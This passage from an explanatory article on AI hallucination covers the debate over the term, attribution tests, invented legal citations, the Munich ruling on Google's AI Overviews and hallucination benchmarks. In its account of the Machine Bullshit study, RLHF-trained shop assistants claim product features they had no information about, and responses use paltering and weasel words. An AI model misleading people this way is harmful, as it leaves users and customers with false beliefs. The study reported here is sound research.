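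Liu and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't remove such choices. Testers still have to decide how to split an answer into claims and which of two conflicting sources to trust, and open-ended questions have no complete reference world to consult. But testers can state their choices, and that seems the most useful part of the proposal, because it would let a reader see why two tests gave the same answer different scores. The framework works best in artificial settings such as chess, where a program can check a claim like "White can capture Black's queen in one move" against the board and the rules without a human judge.

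The same approach covers AI agents, programs that act as well as write. Liu and colleagues describe an agent told to click "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent tries to click a Submit button, it has hallucinated the button. If it correctly identifies the buttons but clicks the wrong one, it has made a planning error.

### The dispute over the word

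Ji and colleagues explain that the word "hallucination" seemed to fit because hallucinated text seems to be based on something real, much as a hallucination in psychology feels real although nothing outside the person causes it. The analogy is imperfect, since people who hallucinate are fooled by their own experience, whereas a language model's readers may be fooled by its text.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that people should stop using the word "hallucination" for false text from language models. Their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, uses the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. Macbeth's perception has gone wrong, but a language model doesn't perceive anything. They also argue that a false sentence isn't a malfunction, since "nothing about the process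 checks whether the text is true".

Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer the term "bullshit" to "hallucination", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, like a student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound knowledgeable, whereas a liar cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

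They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, and so produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text. The case for hard bullshit is more tentative, because it requires treating the program's function, sounding like a normal conversation partner, as something like an intention to deceive.

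They also think the choice of word has practical effects. The word "hallucination" suggests that a model misperceives the world and that better inputs will fix the problem, but a chatbot connected to a database can still misinterpret what it retrieves. The metaphor also makes it easier for companies to blame the program. United Nations University similarly complains that the word presents a predictable failure of the technology as a "charmingly human-like quirk".

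A chatbot's lack of intentions would not be enough to make its output bullshit. A thermometer doesn't intend to tell the truth either, but nobody calls its readings bullshit, because its makers built it so that the reading follows the temperature. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would reply that developers didn't build chatbots to follow the truth in this way. They may be right, but that is a claim about how particular systems work, and it could be true of some models but not others.

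Fisher (2024) takes roughly this position in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. She accepts that a language model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she argues that a model with suitable guardrails need not do so, and that the tendency depends on how the particular model works, as it does with people. Two other critics, Gunkel and Coghlan, would rather identify bullshit by the features of the text than by the process that produced it.

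Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, finds that these replies don't fully answer the original argument on its own terms. He claims that the argument has implausible implications and incoherent broader aims. He also thinks that, in education, talk of bullshit undermines attempts to reduce harm and hides possible benefits.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes the indifference to training with human feedback, which it describes as rewarding fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth". That is too strong, because a trainer who notices that an answer is false will probably rank it lower, so truth has some influence on the reward. Its influence is weakest when trainers can't tell whether an answer is true, which is also when readers most need help.

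A more basic drawback of replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit" is that Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply "bullshit" to everything a chatbot writes, including what is true. Both an accurate summary of the Mill Lane report and one with an invented closing date would count as bullshit. The word may be a fair warning about the technology, but an editor can't use it to identify which sentence to delete.

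"Confabulation" has more support as a direct substitute. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a definition by the memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, who call it "honest lying". A confabulating patient gives false information without knowing it is false or meaning to deceive anyone. This is more like inventing a prizewinner than seeing a floating dagger is, because it involves statements rather than perceptions. But the term still describes a person with a memory and beliefs. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, class both "hallucination" and "confabulation" as "mental metaphors", terms borrowed from descriptions of the human mind.

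United Nations University suggests "model confabulation", "data-driven fabrication" or "factual inconsistency" as alternatives to "hallucination". "Undesirable output" would avoid implying that a model has a mind, but it is too broad to be much use because it also covers insults and overlong summaries. Liu and colleagues think it is unrealistic to ban or replace such an established term. They are probably right, and a new name wouldn't settle what researchers should compare the output with.

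### Measuring indifference to truth

If indifference to truth varies from one model to another, it should be possible to measure it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to do so by comparing what a model claims with what it appears to believe. To estimate the belief, they turn a statement into a multiple-choice question and record the probability the model gives to the answer that the statement is true. Their Bullshit Index is

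$$\text{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here *μ*₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, and *μ*₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false. The standard deviation of all the beliefs is *σ*, and the share of statements the model claims are true is *q*. The quantity *r* is a correlation, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, *r* is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it affirms the first and last and denies the middle two, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs, so *r* is 0 and the index is 1. If it denies the first two and affirms the others, it is consistently lying, but the index is again about 0.01, and only the negative sign of *r* (about −0.99) distinguishes this case from the first.

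A low index doesn't mean that a model is accurate. A model that repeats the Carnegie story because it rates the story as likely to be true can score as well as one that correctly identifies who paid for the library. Liang and colleagues intend this because they want to separate honest mistakes from disregard for the truth. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction when they exclude cases in which training has pushed an uncertain model to sound confident, but their formal test can't identify those cases because it examines only the output. The index also can't be calculated for a model that affirms everything, because there is no *μ*₀, even though a salesman who says yes to every question is a good example of what Frankfurt had in mind.

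The main experiment was in fact about sales. In 3,600 scenarios from a simulated online shop, a customer wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way. Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models from Meta before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of post-training that rewards answers people like. These are the results for the version with 8 billion weights:

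| Information the assistant had | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| None | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models could still identify the truth almost as well as before but reported it less reliably. Evaluators gave more than 80% of the retrained assistant's responses the top rating.

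In one scenario, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, but the assistant had no information about the screen type of two of the three televisions. Before RLHF, it told the customer this. After RLHF, it wrote that these two televisions "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks", without mentioning that their screen type was unknown.

This is some evidence against the view that all language models are equally indifferent to truth. The assistant's claims followed its information fairly closely before RLHF, which weakened the connection. Hicks, Humphries and Slater might deny that a probability on a multiple-choice question is a belief, but the table compares the claims with information that the researchers supplied, so it doesn't depend on whether the model has beliefs. The results are weaker evidence about chatbots in general, because the models were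 small and their training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

Liang and colleagues also calculated the index for two larger OpenAI models of the time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and got 0.987 and 0.952, close to the maximum. These figures are harder to interpret because they come only from scenarios in which the assistant had bad news about a product. The truth therefore hardly varied, and a correlation tends to be low when there is little variation, which raises the index.

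The other half of the study examined style, using OpenAI's o3-mini to check the models' responses for four features: empty rhetoric, weasel words ("many experts say"), unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Reiter's basketball example has the same effect as paltering, but without any suggestion of a motive. In the shop, paltering increased the most after RLHF, and the harm associated with it, measured by how well customers' purchases suited them, nearly doubled. Unverified claims, the category closest to hallucination, also became much more common but were about as harmful as before. Checking only for unsupported statements would therefore have missed the more damaging change.

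Weasel words were the most common of the four on political prompts. Liang and colleagues asked five models from 2024 for political opinions and used o3-mini to check the responses. It flagged weasel words in 36% of the responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83% of those from GPT-4o mini. For one set of prompts about conspiracy theories, it flagged them in 91% of GPT-4o mini's responses.

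These numbers are hard to interpret, partly because a phrase like "many people argue that" is evasive in an advertisement but may accurately describe a political dispute. Norman and colleagues would exempt some hedged statements from the charge of hallucination, while a judge looking for weasel words might count the same hedge against the model. Human judges also found the features hard to agree on, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program matched the majority of judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the majority is a less reliable standard when the judges agree so little.

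The models' responses also changed when the prompt expressed a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint. Paltering in responses from Llama 3.3, a larger model with 70 billion weights, rose from 0% to 19%, and empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36%. Unverified claims reached 54% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models used unsupported assertions and selective truths to fit the viewpoint in the prompt. The labels don't show how many of the unsupported assertions were false, because any claim made without evidence counted as unverified, even if it was true.

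## Why judge text by its consistency with evidence, and not only by its truth?

The main reason to check text against evidence, and not only for truth, is that readers usually can't tell whether each sentence is true. This standard marks down some true statements, which can seem petty. For example, if a summary of the Mill Lane report correctly says that the library opened in 1931, but the report doesn't give the date, the statement is marked down even though readers have learned something correct and few of them will ask where the date came from.

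### What a reader can check

Readers can often check whether a source supports a claim more easily than whether the claim is true. Someone who reads "The library will close in March" would have to ring the council, or wait until March, to find out whether it's true. If the sentence links to a newspaper report, they can find out in a minute whether the report mentions March. They only have to search one short text, whereas evidence about the closure itself could be anywhere.

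People often get around this difficulty by judging the speaker. They would trust a Mill Lane librarian about the closing date more than a stranger on a bus. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. A citation helps because the reader can then judge the newspaper, which has an editor and a reputation, instead of the chatbot.

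Judging text by truth alone also rewards lucky guesses. Suppose the model made up the March date and the library does close in March. If every month was equally likely, the model had a one in twelve chance of being right. It will have the same chance the next time it makes up a month, so its success is no reason to believe the next date. A model that copied the month from the report can use the same method again and be right whenever the report is right.

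This argument is weaker against a model that has learned many facts. Most of the unsupported claims from one small model in the study by Fadeeva and colleagues were true, which can't be luck. The model had learned those facts in training, and a record like that is some reason to trust its next claim. But the reader has to know the model's record on the subject in question. Its accuracy on general questions is a poor guide to its accuracy about a small town's library.

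Support also makes mistakes easier to fix. The newspaper got the vote wrong, so a summary that repeats "7 to 4" is wrong too, but anyone who spots the mistake can follow the citation back to the newspaper. If the newspaper prints a correction, everyone who relied on the report can correct their own version. The March date can't be traced to a source, so a developer who wants to know why the model wrote it has little to examine except billions of weights.

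### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a standard that annotators can apply, called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A statement *s* meets the standard only if the system also supplies identified evidence *P*, such as a Wikipedia paragraph, and an ordinary reader would agree with "According to *P*, *s*." The tester chooses how confident that reader has to be.

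Many sentences need rewriting before they can be tested. In the paper's main example, a user asks a chatbot about George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968, and asks how old he was at the time. The chatbot answers, "he was 25 years old". Nobody could check that sentence out of context, because it doesn't identify the person or the time. The annotator therefore has to test its full meaning, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Linguists call such a rewritten sentence an explicature.

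The evidence is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release. It doesn't give his age, but a reader can work it out, so the statement passes. Whether a statement passes also depends on when someone makes it. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" fits the same paragraph in 2021 but would not have in 2010, since he died in 2001.

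Formally, a sentence has to meet four conditions:

1. The system supplies the evidence *P* along with the sentence.
2. The sentence has a clear meaning in its context.
3. Its explicature is a declarative sentence that makes sense without the conversation. A question such as "Have you heard that album?" doesn't qualify.
4. A reader would accept "According to *P*", followed by the explicature.

Annotators work in two stages. First they see the output and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decide whether they understand everything in the output. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at this stage, because annotators who can see it may use it to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out. If the output is clear enough, the annotators then see the source and decide whether it fully supports *all* the information in the output. The output fails if it has misleading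 wording, missing context or even a slightly altered detail.

The Mill Lane summary would fail because of its last sentence, although the rest passes. This all-or-nothing rule is harsh on long texts, but it catches statements that mislead only in combination. Reiter's basketball report put two players' true scores side by side, which implied that they were teammates. It could pass a sentence-by-sentence check and still fail under this rule.

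Five annotators judged each output in the study, and the majority decided. Any two of them agreed on attribution about 90% of the time. They agreed somewhat less with two of the paper's co-authors, who judged 50 examples from each of two tasks and tended to be stricter. In one case, the chatbot wrote that John Mayer had created a charitable fund, but the matching sentence in the source gave only the surname. The annotators accepted the answer, but the co-authors didn't, because there was some doubt about whether the source meant the same person.

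The table gives some of the results, as a percentage of the outputs that the annotators could understand:

| Text | Evidence | Fully attributable |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from two models that had the relevant passage | The passage | 87–88% |
| Answers from similar models that did not have it | The passage | 22–25% |
| News summaries from a program that copies sentences | The article | 99% |
| News summaries from a model that writes its own sentences | The article | 87% |
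| Journalists' own summaries of their articles | The article | 54% |
| People's replies in conversations based on Wikipedia | One Wikipedia sentence | 16% |

The first two rows are reassuring, since a test of support should detect when a model never saw the evidence. The last two rows are less reassuring. Journalists at CNN and the Daily Mail presumably didn't get almost half of their own stories wrong. They probably included things they knew that weren't in the rest of the article, like the BBC journalists in the study by Maynez and colleagues. The best score went to a program that only copies, because copying is the safest way to be faithful, even though it is rarely the best way to write a summary. Rashkin and colleagues don't present attribution as a measure of overall quality, and they expect testers to measure fluency, relevance and the quality of the source separately.

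### What support guarantees

A text can pass the "according to" test and still be false, as "The vote was 7 to 4" is. Some simple arithmetic shows what support is worth in spite of this. Let *c* be the share of a text's claims that the source supports, *a* the share of those supported claims that are true, and *g* the share of the unsupported claims that are true. Then the share of all the claims that are true is

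$$\text{accuracy}=c\,a+(1-c)\,g$$

A checker can find *c*, the share of claims the source supports, by comparing the text with its source. Readers often have a rough idea of *a*, the share of supported claims that are true, because newspapers and encyclopedias have track records. They seldom have any idea of *g*, the share of unsupported claims that are true, because it depends on what the model happened to learn about the subject. Suppose the source supports 90% of the claims, and 95% of those are true. Then 85.5% of the text's claims are both supported and true, and the unsupported claims could add between zero and ten percentage points to its accuracy. If the source supported every claim and were just as reliable, the reader would know that the text was 95% accurate.

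By the same formula, deleting unsupported claims makes the text less accurate if *g* is larger than *a*, because the unsupported claims are then more accurate than the supported ones. This can happen when someone gives a well-informed model an old medical leaflet, or one of the websites that wrongly credit Andrew Carnegie with paying for the library. The model would do better to rely on what it learned in training. This objection to requiring support becomes more serious as models learn more.

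But the objection is mostly to relying on a bad source, and a model can openly depart from one. It could write that the newspaper reported a vote of 7 to 4 but the council's minutes record 8 to 3, and link to both, so that the reader has the better number and can check it. This doesn't help with true statements that no available source contains. A label such as "not in the report" would at least tell the reader which statements come only from the model. Strict testers would still mark those statements as unsupported, and a user who wants a quick, complete answer may find the labels tiresome.

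The model's selection of claims is harder to deal with. In the formula, *a* refers to the claims the model picked, which may be better or worse than the source as a whole. Suppose the Mill Lane report had also quoted three residents who opposed the closure and one who welcomed it. A summary that quoted only the resident who welcomed it would contain no unsupported claims. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to fail any output that leaves out important context, but people disagree about what is important, particularly in politics. If the report is slanted, a faithful summary will probably be slanted too.

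Support means only that the source contains the text's claims. A reader who trusts the source on these points then has the same reason to trust the text, and a reader who finds a mistake knows where to look for its origin. The source may still be wrong, and the text may select claims from it unfairly.

### Citations that don't support the text

Even this narrow guarantee holds only if the citations support the claims, and many don't. The story summary in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a recent study which found that AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates for searches, regularly include facts their cited sources don't support. A link under an unsupported claim makes it look as though someone has checked it.

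Generated text can also misstate a real and relevant source. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee gave ten models, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude, scientific abstracts and articles to summarise, and analysed almost 5,000 of the summaries. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that the models drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, which is the worst figure, not the average. Exaggeration is hard for a reader to catch because the link leads to a real paper on the right subject, and the reader has to read it fairly closely to notice that it claims less than the summary does.

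Invented sources are easier to catch, and courts have caught many of them. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and a chatbot can produce a plausible case name, court and date for a decision that doesn't exist. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with invented citations. On 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that downloaded the data two days later. An earlier version had 1,352 cases.

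Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reports that fabricated citations were the most common type of incident up to mid-December 2025. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. The order may partly reflect how easy each type is to detect. A judge's clerk can quickly search for a case to establish that it doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to see that a lawyer has misdescribed it.

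Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out everything the courts missed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the list can't be used to measure how often lawyers file invented citations. The rise in cases could come from wider use of chatbots or more suspicious judges, as well as from carelessness.

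The courts have responded by asking for the kind of check that Rashkin and colleagues describe. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules so that filings must verify that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". The second requirement is harder to meet, because a filing can cite a real case that doesn't support its claim.

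Text from specialised software still needs to be checked against evidence. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Writers who know the technology well have made the same mistake with quotations. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier in the year, a reporter who covered AI lost their job after publishing invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent. A quotation is about the easiest thing to check, because it only requires comparing the words with the source.

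### The Munich ruling

The publisher of an unsupported claim may also be held liable for it. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on 28 May 2026 in a case that two affiliated publishing companies had brought against Google. When someone typed the publishing house's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". On two days in January, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name. According to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), the overview had linked the publishers with information about other, genuinely shady companies.

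Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had limited the liability of search engines for the pages they list, because nobody can expect them to vet the whole web. They don't have to act until someone points out an obvious violation. Google wanted the same limit to apply to its overviews.

The Munich court refused. It noted that the overview had its own wording and structure, but it relied mainly on the fact that some of the claims appeared on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other companies, and the first source listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers. The court concluded that these were Google's own statements.

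The court also rejected the comparison with ordinary search results on practical grounds. A search engine can't easily establish whether a stranger's web page is true, but Google could at least have checked its overview against the pages behind it. The argument about what a reader can check therefore also applies to the company that produced the text. The court found that Google had not made this check even after the publishers complained on 2 February. By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed, and a newer version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

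LG München I also reasoned that there would be a gap in legal protection if Google weren't responsible. A company can sue a website that makes a false claim about it to get the error corrected. Here the websites hadn't made the claim, so the publishers would have had nobody else to sue. The March closing date had a similar problem, because it couldn't be traced back to a source.

Truth still mattered because under German law a company normally has to tolerate true factual claims, even damaging ones, but not false ones. Google argued that the publishers hadn't shown the overview to be untrue, and pointed to bad reviews of the publisher, including complaints about subscriptions that customers had paid for and not received. The lack of support helped to establish that the statements were Google's own, while their truth affected whether Google could keep making them. Because the court also relied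 on the overview's wording and structure, the ruling doesn't settle whether Google would be liable for a summary that faithfully repeated someone else's falsehood.

The court granted most of what the publishers wanted, set a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and the theory of liability unusual. The ruling is an interim injunction from a regional court. Connor reports that it was not final in June, when Google said it would appeal.

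### Do readers follow the links?

Google also argued that users could compare the overview with the linked pages and knew not to trust AI blindly, a defence that bears on the whole case for citations. The court replied that people are responsible for what they publish even if a reader could disprove it with some research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to look further. The court added that the overview wouldn't be of much use if everyone had to check every link.

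Research on whether people check a chatbot's answers broadly supports the court. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people searching for information with a chatbot kept relying on it although they had fact-checking tools available. Checking varied by person, with some people always checking and others never doing so. A warmer chatbot also led people to agree more with its incorrect answers.

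*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a similar finding about style by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. People tend to be wary of machines because they assume machines lack intuition and judgement. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a more conversational chatbot weakened this wariness, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Conversational style is not evidence that a statement is true, so it gives readers no good reason to be less wary.

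Liao and Sundar are more hopeful about verification tools, which they found can make users more sceptical. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a tool may help only the people who use it. Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but careful people may be more likely both to seek a second opinion and to answer correctly.

Earlier research found that citations can raise trust, sometimes excessively, as Sohn, Hong and Park note in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. If readers trust a sentence more because it has a link, but don't open the link, a citation that doesn't support the sentence does more harm than no citation. The benefit of attribution depends on someone comparing the sentence with its source, whether that is the reader, an editor or the company that runs the system.

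The comparison also takes time. Even by the end of the project, the trained annotators working for Rashkin and colleagues needed an average of 73 seconds to judge a chatbot's reply and almost four and a half minutes for a news summary. Axios points out that double-checking can use up the hours AI saved, and expects overworked employees to start cutting corners. Someone who asks for a summary to avoid reading an article is unlikely to read it to check the summary.

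## How is hallucination measured, and how often does it happen now?

Checking thousands of outputs from dozens of models by hand is too slow, so large tests usually use a program, often another language model.

The two main kinds of hallucination test are grounded tests, which compare a model's output with the document it worked from, and closed-book tests, which score each answer to a factual question as right, wrong or declined.

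Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on what the testers count. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, answered about 12% of the questions wrongly in a well-known closed-book test, but its hallucination rate was about 57% by the test's own formula.

### Checking an answer against a document

A typical grounded test works like this:

1. The tester gives the model a document and a task, such as summarising it.
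2. A program splits the output into claims, each of which states one thing.
3. The program rewrites any claim that doesn't make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
4. For each claim, it finds the relevant passages in the document.
5. A checker compares the claim with those passages and labels it supported, contradicted or neither.
6. The tester counts the claims that lack support and divides by a total.

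The hallucination rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per claim, per sentence or per summary. The summary of the Mill Lane report made four claims in two sentences: the council voted to close the library, the vote was 7 to 4, the expected saving is £90,000 a year, and the library will close in March. Only the closing date lacks support, so the hallucination rate is 25% of claims, 50% of sentences or 100% of summaries.

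Counting whole outputs is hard on models that write at length. If each claim has a probability *p* of being unsupported, and the errors are independent, the chance that an output with *n* claims contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a summary with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and a summary with twenty has a 64% chance. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower these figures, but a longer summary still has more chances to contain an error.

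Splitting the text can also create errors. If the program turns "Reyes expects the closure to save £90,000 a year" into "The closure will save £90,000 a year", the checker will penalize the model for a claim it never made.

The best-known grounded leaderboard, from the software company Vectara, avoids this by not splitting the text. Each model summarises a set of documents, and a detector called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) scores each summary for consistency with its document. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and the published rate is the share of summaries that do. Vectara later introduced a richer set of documents because so many models had similar top scores on the old set that it no longer separated them.

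CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* lists rates from the newer leaderboard as of May 2026. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 9.8%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10.6%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 10.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 12.0%. Newer models have since replaced several of these. Haiku is Anthropic's small model and Opus a much larger one, so greater size and general ability didn't bring a lower rate here, although the gaps are small.

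Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists this leaderboard under "Factuality and Truthfulness", which is slightly misleading because the leaderboard measures only consistency with a document.

### When the checker is wrong

An automatic checker makes mistakes too, and they matter most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, 5% of them are hallucinated, and the checker correctly classifies 90% of the hallucinated sentences and 90% of the supported ones.

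| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Supported** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 14% of the sentences, almost three times the true hallucination rate, and 68% of its flags are false alarms. Supported sentences outnumber hallucinated ones nineteen to one, so a small error rate on the supported ones produces many false alarms.

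The same checker also understates the difference between good and bad models. If a better model hallucinates in 2% of its sentences, then out of 1,000 sentences the checker flags 18 of the 20 hallucinated ones and 98 of the 980 supported ones, for a measured rate of 11.6%. The measured rate has fallen by only 17%, although the true rate has fallen by 60%.

A tester who knows how often the checker errs can correct for this. If *m* is the share of sentences it flags, *s* the share of hallucinated sentences it catches and *f* the share of supported sentences it wrongly flags, the true rate is

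$$p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

For the first model this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of *f*. If the model's style confuses the checker slightly and it wrongly flags 12% of supported sentences instead of 10%, the corrected rate comes out at 7.4% instead of 5%. Differences of one or two percentage points between models on an automatic leaderboard could easily arise this way.

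One remedy is to give the checker examples marked by people. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), partly the work of former Vectara staff, describes a method called FaithJudge, in which people mark the hallucinations in several models' summaries of an article. A language model then uses these examples to judge a new summary of the same article. FaithJudge agreed with human judges notably more often than existing automatic methods did. However, it works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated, so it can compare models on a fixed set of documents but can't monitor what a model writes for its users.

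*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested popular hallucination detectors on answers that models had based on retrieved documents, and found "ample room" for improvement. Simply asking a language model to judge the answer worked about as well as more specialised methods. The study also found that errors in the human labels made detection worse. Some of these errors are hard to avoid because annotators often disagree about what a text implies.

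### Right, wrong or declined

Closed-book tests are easier to mark because each question has a short answer that somebody has looked up in advance. The difficulty is how to score a model that declines to answer.

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 500 |
| Wrong | 300 | 100 |
| Declined | 100 | 400 |
| **Wrong answers as a share of:** | | |
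| all questions | 30% | 10% |
| attempted questions | 33% | 17% |
| questions not answered correctly | 75% | 20% |

Someone could truthfully report Model A's hallucination rate as 30%, 33% or 75%. Model A gives false answers to 30% of all questions, which is how often users will get one. False answers make up 33% of its attempts, a more useful figure for someone who already has an answer and wonders whether to believe it. When Model A doesn't know the answer, it guesses 75% of the time.

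These percentages don't settle which model is better, because A also gives 100 more right answers, and the choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses *k* points. Model A scores 600 − 300*k* and Model B scores 500 − 100*k*, which are equal when *k* is one half. Model A is therefore better for a pub quiz without penalties, while Model B is better for checking the dose of a drug, where a wrong answer does far more than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

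### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is one of the most closely watched closed-book tests. Its 6,000 questions are drawn from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics across business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

The company released a revised version, v1.1, in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it dropped questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. The new version has 3,000 private questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). Models answer each question once, in their own words and without tools such as web search.

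Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

This is the last measure in the table for Models A and B, except that the denominator includes partly correct answers as well as refusals. A separate net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Model A would score 30 and Model B 40.

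The table below shows four leading models. The Fable figures come from the benchmark's own page, and the others from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of wrong and declined answers, Fable's hallucination rate and Opus's accuracy are approximate because they are calculated from the published figures. The word in brackets is the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

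| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4–5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers. It answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to get wrong, but when it can't answer correctly, it is slightly more likely than Opus to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Someone who chose between them by hallucination rate alone would pick Opus and get more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

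Choosing between Fable and Carbon is harder. Carbon achieves its low rate by declining, or only partly answering, more than a third of the questions. By the same reasoning as for Models A and B, Fable is the better choice unless a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong answer to a medical or legal question may well do that much harm.

OpenAI's newest models resemble Fable more than Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra was second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, which puts it between Opus's 65% and Fable's 79%. It therefore answered between 12% and 21% of all questions wrongly.

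A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a very low rate doesn't show that a model knows anything. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards. This is why the company also publishes accuracy and gives it twice the weight of the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models.

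The rate also becomes less precise as models improve. Fable's rate is based on only the 630 or so questions, out of 3,000, that it did not answer correctly, so chance alone could move it by about four percentage points in either direction. Fable's and Argon's rates also cover different sets of questions. Fable's 630 are presumably very hard, while Argon's roughly 1,560 include many that Fable could answer.

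### A year of AA-Omniscience results

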